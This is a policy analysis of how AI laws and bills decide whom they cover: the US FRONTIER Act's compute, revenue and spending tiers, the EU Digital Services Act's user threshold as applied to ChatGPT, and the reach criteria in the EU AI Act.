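The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) combined the usual compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations with two revenue tests. A company that had trained or begun to train a frontier model counted as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $50 million in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers had to publish a report with each new model and report safety incidents within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million counted as large frontier developers and also had to write and follow a safety framework and pay a licensed outside organisation to check it every six months.

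The FRONTIER Act took its $500 million figure from state law and added a new $50 million figure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws use revenue only to decide who has the heavier duties.

Under the draft, a laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence could raise billions of dollars from investors, train frontier models for years and have no duties as long as it sold almost nothing. The draft also measured revenue by calendar year, as SB 53 does, so a company that earned $40 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would have had no duties until January 2028.

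For three years, the draft would also have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois most. A laboratory without revenue would therefore probably have lost its light duties under those laws without gaining any federal ones.

### The three tiers of the July bill

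Obernolte and Trahan introduced a rewritten version on 23 July with four other members of the two parties. The new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It needs no minimum revenue or spending.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months.
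- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period.

Each tier has all the duties of the one below it. The table shows what each adds.

| Tier | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; obey emergency orders |
| Large | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Department of Commerce; send it regular summaries of risks from internal use |
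| Very large | Hire a licensed organisation for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly audit of a large developer checks whether the company follows its own framework, while the continuing assessment of a very large one evaluates whether the framework is good enough. The June draft required both from any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The July bill extended the framework duty to some companies with much less revenue, but limited the most demanding review to the few with at least $10 billion in development spending.

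The base tier is stronger than its equivalent in California. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, and the government can seek up to $1 million a day for each violation, whatever the size of the company. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Three developers

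These invented companies have each trained a frontier model. The figures are totals for the past 36 months, and the June column assumes that revenue came in evenly.

| Revenue | Development spending | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | No duties | Frontier developer |
| $60 million | $1.2 billion | No duties | Large |
| $6 billion | $9 billion | Large | Large |

The July bill narrowed the gap in the June draft but did not close it. The first company, a laboratory, has spent two and a half times as much as the second, but it still needs no safety framework, audit or registration because it has no sales.

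A developer that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require to have a framework may have few other duties in practice. It has to publish its report only when it "deploys" a model, which the bill defines as making the model available to a third party, so a developer that uses its models only internally never has to publish one. Even if it did release a model, the report would have to include only those risk assessments that it carried out under a framework, which it needn't have. It would have to report a theft or a loss of control, but the government might not otherwise know that it had a frontier model.

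The third company easily passes the $5 billion revenue test but falls $1 billion short of the spending test. An auditor would check that it kept its promises, but no licensed assessor would have to judge whether those promises were adequate. The bill also requires licensed assessors to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk, and none of the three companies would have an outside assessor with that duty.

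### Adding up 36 months

The July bill and the Carnegie proposal both set a $1 billion threshold, but the bill's is much lower in practice because it covers three years of spending instead of one. A company reaches it by spending an average of about $333 million a year. The bill's $50 million revenue threshold also covers three years, so it averages less than $17 million a year.

Developers have to recalculate both totals on the first day of every month, which removes most of the delay in SB 53. The fast-growing company described earlier earned $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027, but became a large developer in California only in January 2028. If its revenue came in evenly during each year and it had none before 2026, it would pass the July bill's $50 million test by 1 August 2026. If it had also spent $1 billion, it would be a large developer from that date and have 90 days to publish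 its framework.

Monthly recalculation also makes postponing revenue less useful, since moving a sale from December to January would delay a company's coverage by a month or two instead of a year.

But the totals count only past spending. A new developer that spends $150 million a month reaches $1 billion in its seventh month, whereas the Carnegie definition, which includes planned spending, could cover it from the start. The long window also keeps developers in a tier after they stop spending. A developer that spends $1.2 billion in one year and nothing afterwards stays above the spending threshold for more than two years. This is sensible if the developer still has the model, because thieves could steal the weights.

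### What counts as spending, and whose

The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, no matter how the company treats them in its accounts or tax returns. This solves one of the accounting problems with the Carnegie proposal, because a company can't stay below the threshold by spreading the cost of its chips over several years.

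The definition does not mention the cost of serving customers, so a company that uses the same chips for research and for customers must still divide the cost of those chips between the two uses. It is also unclear from the text whether a laboratory that signs a ten-year cloud contract "incurs" the full price when it signs or gradually, as it uses the computing. Free computing from an investor that does not control the laboratory probably does not count, because the laboratory neither pays for it nor owes anything.

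The definition covers all AI, including a car maker's work on self-driving. A company with a large self-driving programme could therefore become a large developer after training a single frontier model, even if the model accounted for little of its spending. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation. Casper and colleagues would exempt such spending when its only purpose is to reduce risk. Under the bill, a developer that has spent $950 million could become a large developer by spending another $50 million to protect its model from theft. Few companies would leave a valuable model unprotected to avoid an audit, but Congress could easily remove the incentive by adding the exemption.

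The affiliate rule looks like a drafting mistake. It adds the figures of companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but doesn't mention direct control. Suppose a car maker with $10 billion in sales directly owns a laboratory that has spent $2 billion and sold nothing. Read literally, the rule would leave out the car maker's revenue and put the laboratory in the lowest tier. If a holding company stood between them, the rule would include the revenue and the laboratory would be a large developer. The June draft had the same wording. A court might reject the literal reading because the result is so odd, but a few extra words would fix the problem.

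Developers have to register only if they reach the large tier. A company that calculates its spending as $990 million therefore has nothing to file, and nobody outside the company routinely checks its totals.

### What the revenue condition adds

Once a law counts spending, the revenue condition in the large tier exempts only frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years but have no more than $50 million in total revenue. It is hard to see why the law should exempt them.

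The cost of compliance is a weak reason. The $5 million yearly programme in the earlier illustration would cost $15 million over three years, or 1.5% of the smallest budget that reaches the spending threshold. Even if audits made the programme four times as expensive, it would cost 6% of that budget.

The exemption also does not protect start-ups in the usual sense, because that protection comes from the $1 billion spending condition and would survive without any revenue condition. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that the bill spares smaller innovators by "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) likewise describes the higher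 tiers as "keyed to" development spending.

A better defence is that a company with no sales has few outside users, so fewer people can misuse its models. But several duties in the large tier concern dangers inside the company. The framework must cover protection against theft and decisions about using a model internally, and the regular summaries deal only with internal use. These duties matter most for a laboratory that does not release its strongest model. The defence also fails for a developer that gives its models away, because it could have millions of users and almost no revenue.

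Removing the revenue condition from the large tier would close the gap with little burden on anyone else. If Congress wanted to exempt non-commercial research, it could do so directly, as New York did for universities.

The condition has more effect in the top tier, because AI companies usually spend money before they earn it. A developer that had spent $12 billion and earned $4 billion would avoid the continuing assessment until its revenue also reached the threshold. Some delay is easier to defend here, since the developer would already have a framework and a yearly audit, but the risk from its models would not depend on when it earned revenue.

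The July bill's spending condition corrects a fault in SB 53 by keeping a big retailer that trained one frontier model in the lowest tier unless it has also spent $1 billion on AI.

However, the joint test would leave some developers with lighter duties than they have in California. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $700 million in development spending over three years has the heavier duties in California but would have only the base duties under the July bill. California could not make up the difference, because the bill bars states from placing new duties on developers in three areas (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting). The sponsors' summary names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of this ban.

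### Thresholds that can only rise

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The bill directs this official to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. The official must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, the changing cost of training, inflation and the effect on the companies concerned. But the bill only allows the official to "increase" the thresholds.

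Under the June draft, the director of a federal AI centre would instead have recommended each year from 2028 whether to update the main definitions, but would have had no power to change them.

There are reasonable arguments for a power to release companies from the law but not to extend it to others. Extending a law to companies that Congress left out is a bigger step than releasing companies from it, and many legislators would want to make that decision themselves. Supporters of SB 1047 similarly reassured small developers by pointing out that no official could lower its $100 million floor. A company just below a threshold can also plan and raise money more easily if it knows that only a new Act of Congress can bring it under the heavier duties.

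Spending on AI is also rising so fast that a fixed threshold would soon cover firms well behind the leaders. The Carnegie proposal has the same problem. Raising the threshold would keep the law focused on the leaders.

But the bill's criterion is catastrophic risk, and a model doesn't become safe because a better one exists. If a model released in 2026 could help someone make a biological weapon, a model with the same ability will still be dangerous in 2029, when it is far behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would fit the criterion if evidence showed that models near the old threshold were harmless, or if society had become better protected against them. Inflation would also justify a small increase.

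Falling costs are a reason to lower the thresholds over time. Even at the slowest rate of efficiency gain cited earlier, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations when the bill becomes law would take little more than a tenth of that by the first review, two years later. If the total cost of developing such a model only halved each year, a $1 billion project would cost $250 million by then. Even if the official found that models below both thresholds presented a catastrophic risk, the official could not lower either threshold.

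The compute threshold is the more urgent problem, because every tier depends on it. A company that has spent $20 billion on AI would have no duties under the bill if its largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The efficient Claude models of 2026 show that this gap already matters. Only Congress could close it, because the bill would block new state rules in the areas those duties cover, including rules that impose the same duties at lower thresholds.

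The one-way rule might not even work well for developers. Read literally, it gives the official no power to reverse a mistaken increase. A cautious official would therefore have good reason never to raise a threshold, which would leave the followers covered.

Congress could address most of the concern about small companies by letting the official lower the compute threshold only for developers that already pass the spending test. Start-ups would then not come under the law unexpectedly, and a company with a $20 billion budget still could not avoid it by using less compute to train its models.

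### The bill's status and the rival proposals

The House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes a different coverage test in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover a developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The test has no revenue condition, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales. The regulator would adjust the compute threshold as efficiency improves and eventually replace it with a definition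 based on capabilities. States could still pass stricter laws.

ARI says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. The table compares Anthropic's blueprint, the June framework described above, with the other proposals.

| Proposal | Training compute | Money condition | Laboratory with no revenue that spent $3 billion in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
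| June draft | More than 10²⁶ | More than $50 million in revenue last year; $500 million for heavier duties | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ | None for base duties; revenue and spending for heavier ones | Base duties |
| ARI | At least 10²⁶ | At least $100 million on training in the past year | All duties, if enough of the money went on training in the past year |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered in any year when it spends more than $1 billion |

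Anthropic's spending threshold is about three times as high as the FRONTIER Act's, because it applies to a single year. It would miss the second invented company above, which spent $1.2 billion over three years and sold very little. But Anthropic's lower compute threshold would cover many of the efficient models that the FRONTIER Act leaves out, including Anthropic's own.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic said the bill "represents the proposals" in its framework (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). If the bill includes the framework's coverage test, it would apply to more models than the FRONTIER Act but give the government less power over them. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) called the bill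 much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. After similar complaints from safety advocates, Anthropic promised to revise part of the text (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

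## ChatGPT and the European Union's 45 million user threshold

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA) uses a threshold based on a service's number of users, unlike the American laws and bills described so far, which use a developer's computing or money. The DSA governs how websites and apps deal with illegal content and other online harms. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT as one of these services, a formal decision that the strictest rules apply to it.

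### Reach as a source of risk

The 45 million threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population. According to the DSA's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, a service's risks may have a disproportionate impact once it reaches a significant share of the population. Reach therefore serves as a proxy for risk, regardless of what the service does. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines) puts Wikipedia, with 151 million users, in the same class as TikTok, with 136 million.

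The fashion retailer Zalando argued in court that a qualitative test would identify risky services better than a user threshold. The EU's General Court disagreed in September 2025, reasoning that a marketplace with 45 million users can help sell dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the population, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). Garot, in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, notes that the court still seemed to accept that some kinds of platform are riskier than others.

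The theory behind the user threshold fits social networks best. Posts spread from one user to another, so doubling the number of users may more than double the harm. A conversation with a chatbot normally stays private, so harm probably grows only in proportion to the number of users. But a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, and a slanted answer about an election matters more if a tenth of the population might see it.

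A user threshold has an advantage over a compute threshold, because more efficient training doesn't weaken it. A chatbot with enough users has the same duties whether its model took 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations to train.

### Counting active recipients

Companies count their own users. At least every six months, they must publish an average for the previous six months on their websites. Averaging delays coverage of fast-growing services. A service that starts with 20 million users and gains 10 million a month has 70 million by the time its six-month average reaches 45 million.

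The DSA calls a user an "active recipient" and defines the term by type of service. On a platform, it means anyone who posts information or sees what others have posted, with or without an account. On a search engine, it means anyone who submits a query and sees the results, but not the owners of the websites in those results.

Under the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), which is non-binding staff guidance, a marketplace must count people who look at a listing without buying anything, as well as its traders and advertisers. Where possible, a company should also count someone who uses both a phone and a laptop only once, but the DSA does not allow it to track people for that purpose. It may leave out bots it can identify.

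The Commission can ask a company to explain its calculation. It can also rely on other data if it lets the company respond before deciding. The DSA also allows the Commission to issue a binding counting method, but it had not done so when Garot wrote in 2026.

A designated service has four months to comply with the extra duties. The Commission must end the designation if the service stays below 45 million users for a whole year.

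### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a separate EU law, also has a 45 million user threshold, but it is meant to limit market power. It restricts "gatekeepers", large companies that businesses depend on to reach customers. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above its rivals' in search results. The table compares the two laws.

| | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act |
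|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reduce risks to society | Limit market power |
| Company's size | No test | At least €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one |
| End users in the EU | 45 million a month, averaged over six months | 45 million a month in each of the last three financial years |
| Business users in the EU | No separate test | 10,000 a year in each of the last three financial years |
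| Effect of meeting the tests | The Commission designates the service | The Commission presumes that the company is a gatekeeper, but the company can argue otherwise |

A company can meet the DMA's financial test through either its turnover or its market value, but it must also meet both user tests and offer the service in at least three EU countries. The financial test makes sense in a competition law. Wikipedia has enough readers to affect public debate, but the foundation that runs it does not have the turnover or market value of a gatekeeper.

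European Union legislators also wrote a counting method into an annex to the DMA, which the DSA lacks.

### Ten months from the first count to designation

OpenAI has published the following EU user numbers for ChatGPT's search function. The first two come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

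| Period ending | Average monthly users |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

On 22 October 2025, OpenAI published a figure of 120.4 million monthly users for ChatGPT, more than two and a half times the threshold. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* nevertheless called a designation hypothetical, because ChatGPT was not strictly a search service.

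In April 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the DSA might cover large language models but that the Commission had to analyse this "case-by-case", according to The News' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published the 159 million figure on 27 April and that the Commission was still considering how to classify the service. In July the Commission signalled that it might act as soon as August. It later designated ChatGPT under the DSA, as The Next Web reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

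The designation came just over ten months after the first count above the threshold, and the extra duties apply only from January 2027. The difficulty was ChatGPT's legal category, since the DSA's threshold applies only to online platforms and online search engines. Neither side disputed that ChatGPT had enough users. The EU adopted the DSA on 19 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and did not include a category for chatbots.

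### Search engine or platform

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and an online platform as a service that stores information its users supply and spreads it to the public at their request. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers fits the first definition reasonably well, but one that answers only from what it learned in training fits neither.

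Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, favour classifying ChatGPT as a search engine. They also argued for this in 2023, when OpenAI was about to give ChatGPT access to the web. They add that OpenAI's DSA reports had treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024, so OpenAI had already accepted the label for at least part of the product.

Joan Barata, an expert on internet law, objected in October 2025 that only some of ChatGPT's features are search. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, he distinguished tools that only help people to search from tools that write elaborate answers, even if those answers start from a search. The distinction is real, but it would be hard to base a law on it, because Google and other ordinary search engines now put written summaries above their links and are still search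 engines.

Classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI duties to moderate content, but it might also have helped the company in court. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that platform law includes a "safe harbour" that protects companies from liability for content their users upload. The classification would have implied that ChatGPT's answers are somebody else's content.

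The label alone would probably not have given OpenAI this protection, because a company still has to show that the information came from a user. In Zalando's case, the General Court held that the company was a platform for products sold by outside sellers but not for products it sold itself, because it supplied the information about those. ChatGPT's answers seem closer to Zalando's own product pages than to an outside seller's, which is a good reason not to treat ordinary chatbot answers as platform content.

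A product can still belong to both categories if different functions meet the two definitions. Access Now's *VLOPs or flops* gives the example of Google Maps, which is mainly for navigation but counts as a platform because users post reviews on it. If ChatGPT had a feature that let users publish their work to the public, the Commission could assess that feature as a platform and count its users separately.

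The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and classifies this "hybrid service" as a search engine. The Commission had not published the decision itself by 6 November 2026, so its full reasoning was unknown.

### The search function or the whole service

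It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. There are at least three readings:

- **Search only.** If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the DSA applies. If the user then discusses whom to vote for, it may not. Stan attributes this example to reporting by Politico. The Commission has designated parts of services before. It designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messages, and WhatsApp for its public Channels.
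- **The whole service.** The Commission's decision names ChatGPT and not ChatGPT search, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* points out.
- **Search and whatever is connected to it.** The DSA requires a company to assess risks from a designated service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one of these.

The third reading seems the most practical. The same model may write answers with and without web search, and ChatGPT can switch between the two within one conversation. An auditor could hardly assess how the model presents search results without examining the model itself. The hardest cases are harms unrelated to search, such as a lonely user becoming dependent on the chatbot. The Commission's announcement includes harm to users' mental well-being among the risks to assess, but on the narrow reading OpenAI could leave out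 conversations in which ChatGPT never searched the web.

Deciding what to regulate is separate from deciding which users to count. OpenAI's figures include only people who used ChatGPT for search, as a spokesperson confirmed in a report cited by PYMNTS. ChatGPT was above the threshold even without its other users.

The method of counting users could determine whether the Commission can designate a smaller chatbot as a very large search engine. Suppose a chatbot has 80 million monthly users in the EU, and half of them receive at least one answer based on a web search. Its search count is 40 million, so the Commission could not designate it. If the developer changed the model to search more often, the count could pass 45 million without any new users. The developer could also keep the count down by having the model answer more questions from memory, which might make the answers less accurate.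 Some of the growth in OpenAI's figures may come from ChatGPT searching more often rather than from new users.

### The duties and what they miss

OpenAI must assess the "systemic risks" of the service every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The DSA groups these risks into four categories:

- illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and media freedom;
- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
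- harm to public health, children and people's physical or mental well-being.

OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit each year, give approved researchers access to data and contribute to the cost of supervision. Because ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026, OpenAI must keep a public archive of them, showing who paid for them and whom they targeted (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

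A new assessment is also due before the release of any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The law firm Slaughter and May expects AI companies to find this harder than older online services do, because they update their models so often and have little guidance. The duty is tied to public release, so it does not require OpenAI to test a model before or during training.

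The user threshold misses several ways AI can cause harm. One is through other companies' products. If a bank builds an assistant on an OpenAI model, the customers who use it don't add to ChatGPT's user count. Ten such products with 10 million users each would reach up to 100 million people, but each product would be far below the threshold.

A service's user count also excludes people who run a downloaded model on their own computers and staff who use an unreleased model inside the company that developed it.

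The threshold is also poorly suited to preventing catastrophic misuse by a few people. Suppose one user in 10 million tries to make a biological weapon. A chatbot with 160 million users would have 16 such people, and one with 10 million would have one. The larger service creates more risk if both models are equally capable and well guarded, but one successful attempt is enough for a catastrophe. Somebody with this aim would also look for the chatbot with the weakest safeguards, which may be a small one. British legislators had a similar dispute about small websites with dangerous content.

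For ChatGPT, the DSA might cover some of this danger, since public security is on the law's list of systemic risks and, under the recitals, companies should consider how severe and irreversible a harm would be. But the provider of an equally capable chatbot with 10 million users would have no duty under the DSA to assess systemic risks.

### Disputed counts

Companies count their own users, so a company whose service is near the threshold has a reason to choose the method that gives the lowest number. In 2023 the digital rights group Access Now compared the numbers companies declared with their marketing materials, financial reports and other evidence. The table shows four services with declared numbers below 45 million users.

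| Service | Declared users | Access Now's evidence | Designated by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Over 38 million | At least 135 million EU users in 2021 | No |
| Pornhub | 33 million | 2.5 billion visits worldwide in March 2023 | Yes |
| Vinted | Over 37 million | 45 million users in 2021 | No |
| Discord | "Well below 45 million" | About 33 million users in France and Germany | No |

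A person can visit a site many times a month, so Pornhub's number of visits isn't its number of users. Part of the gap in Telegram's numbers may also be legitimate, because the DSA counts only the users of functions that spread content to the public, which excludes private messaging. But a company's own number isn't final. The Commission concluded that Pornhub had more than 45 million users and designated it in December 2023.

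Some companies don't publish their user numbers. The photo site Pexels states only that it had fewer than 45 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, and the law firm Pinsent Masons described a similar statement from eBay. Outsiders can't tell whether such a service is just below the threshold or far below it. Pinsent Masons adds that regulators can demand that companies explain their calculations.

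Whether a platform exceeds the threshold can depend as much on how it defines a user as on whether it reports honestly. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users in the EU, barely above the threshold, and 132.5 million visits by people who were not logged in. Access Now's *Mapping of Very Large Online Platforms (VLOPs)* (2023) quotes Facebook as saying it counts only people who are registered and logged in, although the Commission's guidance includes anyone who sees the content.

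Zalando's case was about whether the users of two functions on one website could be counted separately. Zalando estimated, from outside sellers' share of sales, that about 30 million people a month used the part of its shop where those sellers offer goods. The Commission counted all of the site's users, more than 83 million. The General Court accepted the higher figure because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen information from outside sellers. For some products, the page looked the same whoever the seller was, and customers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size.

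The ruling gives companies a reason to measure each function separately, as OpenAI does for search. Zalando now reports 74.5 million users for its own retail business and 26.8 million for outside sellers' content. If the lower number counted, Zalando would be far below the 45 million threshold. It has appealed the ruling to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

Garot explains that the General Court tolerated some overcounting because designation depends only on whether a service passes the threshold. That is reasonable for a service with 83 million users, but not for one as close to the threshold as Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT. Roblox reported 46.6 million users, so an overcount of 4% would mean that its true number was below 45 million.

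Exact user numbers also affect the supervisory fee, which the Commission divides among designated services partly by their number of users. According to the General Court of the European Union's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the Commission estimated user numbers for the 2023 fees with data from the research firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb. The court allowed outside estimates but annulled the fees charged to TikTok and Meta because the Commission should have set out its method in a separate legal act. It gave the Commission a year to do this and held that "active recipient" must have one meaning throughout the DSA. The Commission has appealed. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) lists new challenges to the fee from Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the pornography site Stripchat.

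A company may be able to stay below the threshold by dividing a service. The DSA counts each service separately and has no affiliate rule that would combine the users of different services. A company that offers the same service on several websites must count their users together, but a company that ran two different chatbots with 40 million users each would have two services below the threshold. The DMA expressly forbids companies from dividing services to avoid its thresholds.

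Even under the DMA, a change to a product can remove users from the count. At the end of July 2023, Meta limited how many advertisements each person could publish on Facebook Marketplace. The Commission had identified business users by a criterion based on those advertisements, and after the change nobody met it. In June 2026 the General Court annulled Marketplace's designation, partly because the Commission had ignored the change, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace*. A chatbot's developer could similarly redesign the search function whose users the Commission counts.

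### Other chatbots and the prospect of a gatekeeper designation

ChatGPT was still the only chatbot on the Commission's list in early November 2026. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* expects the Commission's reasoning to apply to any assistant with live web search, since the Commission looked at what ChatGPT does, not what OpenAI calls it. Small assistants are well below the threshold. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* page estimates that its Duck.ai had 0.6 million monthly users in the EU in June 2026, with a margin of error about as large as the estimate.

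An AI system can also come under the stricter rules as part of a service that the Commission has already designated. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Researchers are also using their right to data under the DSA to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. But a standalone chatbot that never searched the web might not be designated even with 200 million users, because it would be neither a search engine nor a platform.

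Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that a DMA designation for OpenAI "no longer looks far-fetched". The DMA covers search engines, though it does not list generative AI as a service. Investors value OpenAI at far more than the €75 billion threshold, and ChatGPT search has several times the required number of end users. OpenAI may also easily meet the threshold for business users, because the DMA's annex counts businesses whose websites a search engine indexes, whereas the DSA does not count website owners.

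The main obstacle is the requirement to pass the user test for three years. ChatGPT search had only 11.2 million users in the period to October 2024, so it probably first passed the test in 2025 and would complete the three years at the end of 2027. The Commission can act earlier after a market investigation, but it would have to show that businesses depend on ChatGPT to reach customers and that ChatGPT's position is secure or soon will be. It could also try to classify ChatGPT as a virtual assistant under the DMA, which might let it count all of ChatGPT's users and not only those who search.

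The Commission also appears to see chatbots as challengers in the search market. According to Search Engine Journal, it decided in July 2026 that a chatbot that searches the web may be entitled to data from Google's search engine if the chatbot itself counts as a search engine under the DMA. Google Search still had 364 million monthly users in the EU, about twice as many as ChatGPT search.

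## User numbers in the AI laws of the EU, California, South Korea and China

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to ChatGPT only because ChatGPT can search the web. Several governments have also put user numbers into rules written for AI, under which it doesn't matter whether a chatbot counts as a search engine. Most of these thresholds are between 10,000 and one million users, far below the DSA's 45 million, and the duties they trigger range from testing a model for dangerous abilities to appointing a local agent.

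### Ten thousand businesses in the EU's AI Act

Developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have the heaviest duties under the AI Act. They must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* (the European Commission's copy of the provision, as amended to July 2026). The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it finds, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

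Annex XIII of the EU AI Act has seven criteria. Five concern the model itself, including its size, training data and test results. The other two concern its reach. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no figure. (The wording of both is from artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the Act.)

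Signing up 10,000 European businesses does not automatically give a developer new duties, and the developer does not have to notify the Commission. The figure settles only one of the seven criteria, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of them. Commission guidance from the AI Act Service Desk adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so a model with few users could still qualify.

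A threshold of 10,000 businesses is low for a market with more than 30 million of them. It is also crude, because every business counts the same. A model that runs customer service for 50 large banks falls far below the threshold, although it may affect far more people than a model used by 10,000 freelance translators, which meets it.

The words "made available" are also ambiguous. Suppose a cloud company with 50,000 registered business customers in the EU adds a new model to its catalogue, and 300 of them try it. The count could be the 300 who tried the model or all 50,000 who could have, in which case the model meets the threshold on its first day.

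### How reach became one criterion among seven

Reach had a much larger role in earlier versions of the Act. In July 2023 the digital policy group Open Future suggested extra duties only for models that well-resourced organisations deploy at scale, as it recalls in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*. That October, Spain, which then chaired the negotiations among EU governments, proposed three tiers. Every foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) would have had transparency duties, and "very capable" models, identified by training compute, would have had more. The third tier would have covered general-purpose AI systems in wide use, identified by their number of registered business or retail users.

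Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* argues for putting the full duties only on the largest providers, because they can better afford to comply and because a mistake by a firm with few customers does much less damage. These two reasons support the same decision about whether a provider should have the full duties more often when its size is measured by users than by revenue or training cost.

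Industry groups disliked the plan. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with three AI companies including Germany's Aleph Alpha, argued that fixed metrics would need constant updating and be easy to get around. It proposed dividing models by openness instead. Developers that published their model and risk documents would have had no further duties, while closed developers would have needed outside testing and audits. This would have avoided counting users, but it would also have exempted a dangerous model if its developer released it with the required documents.

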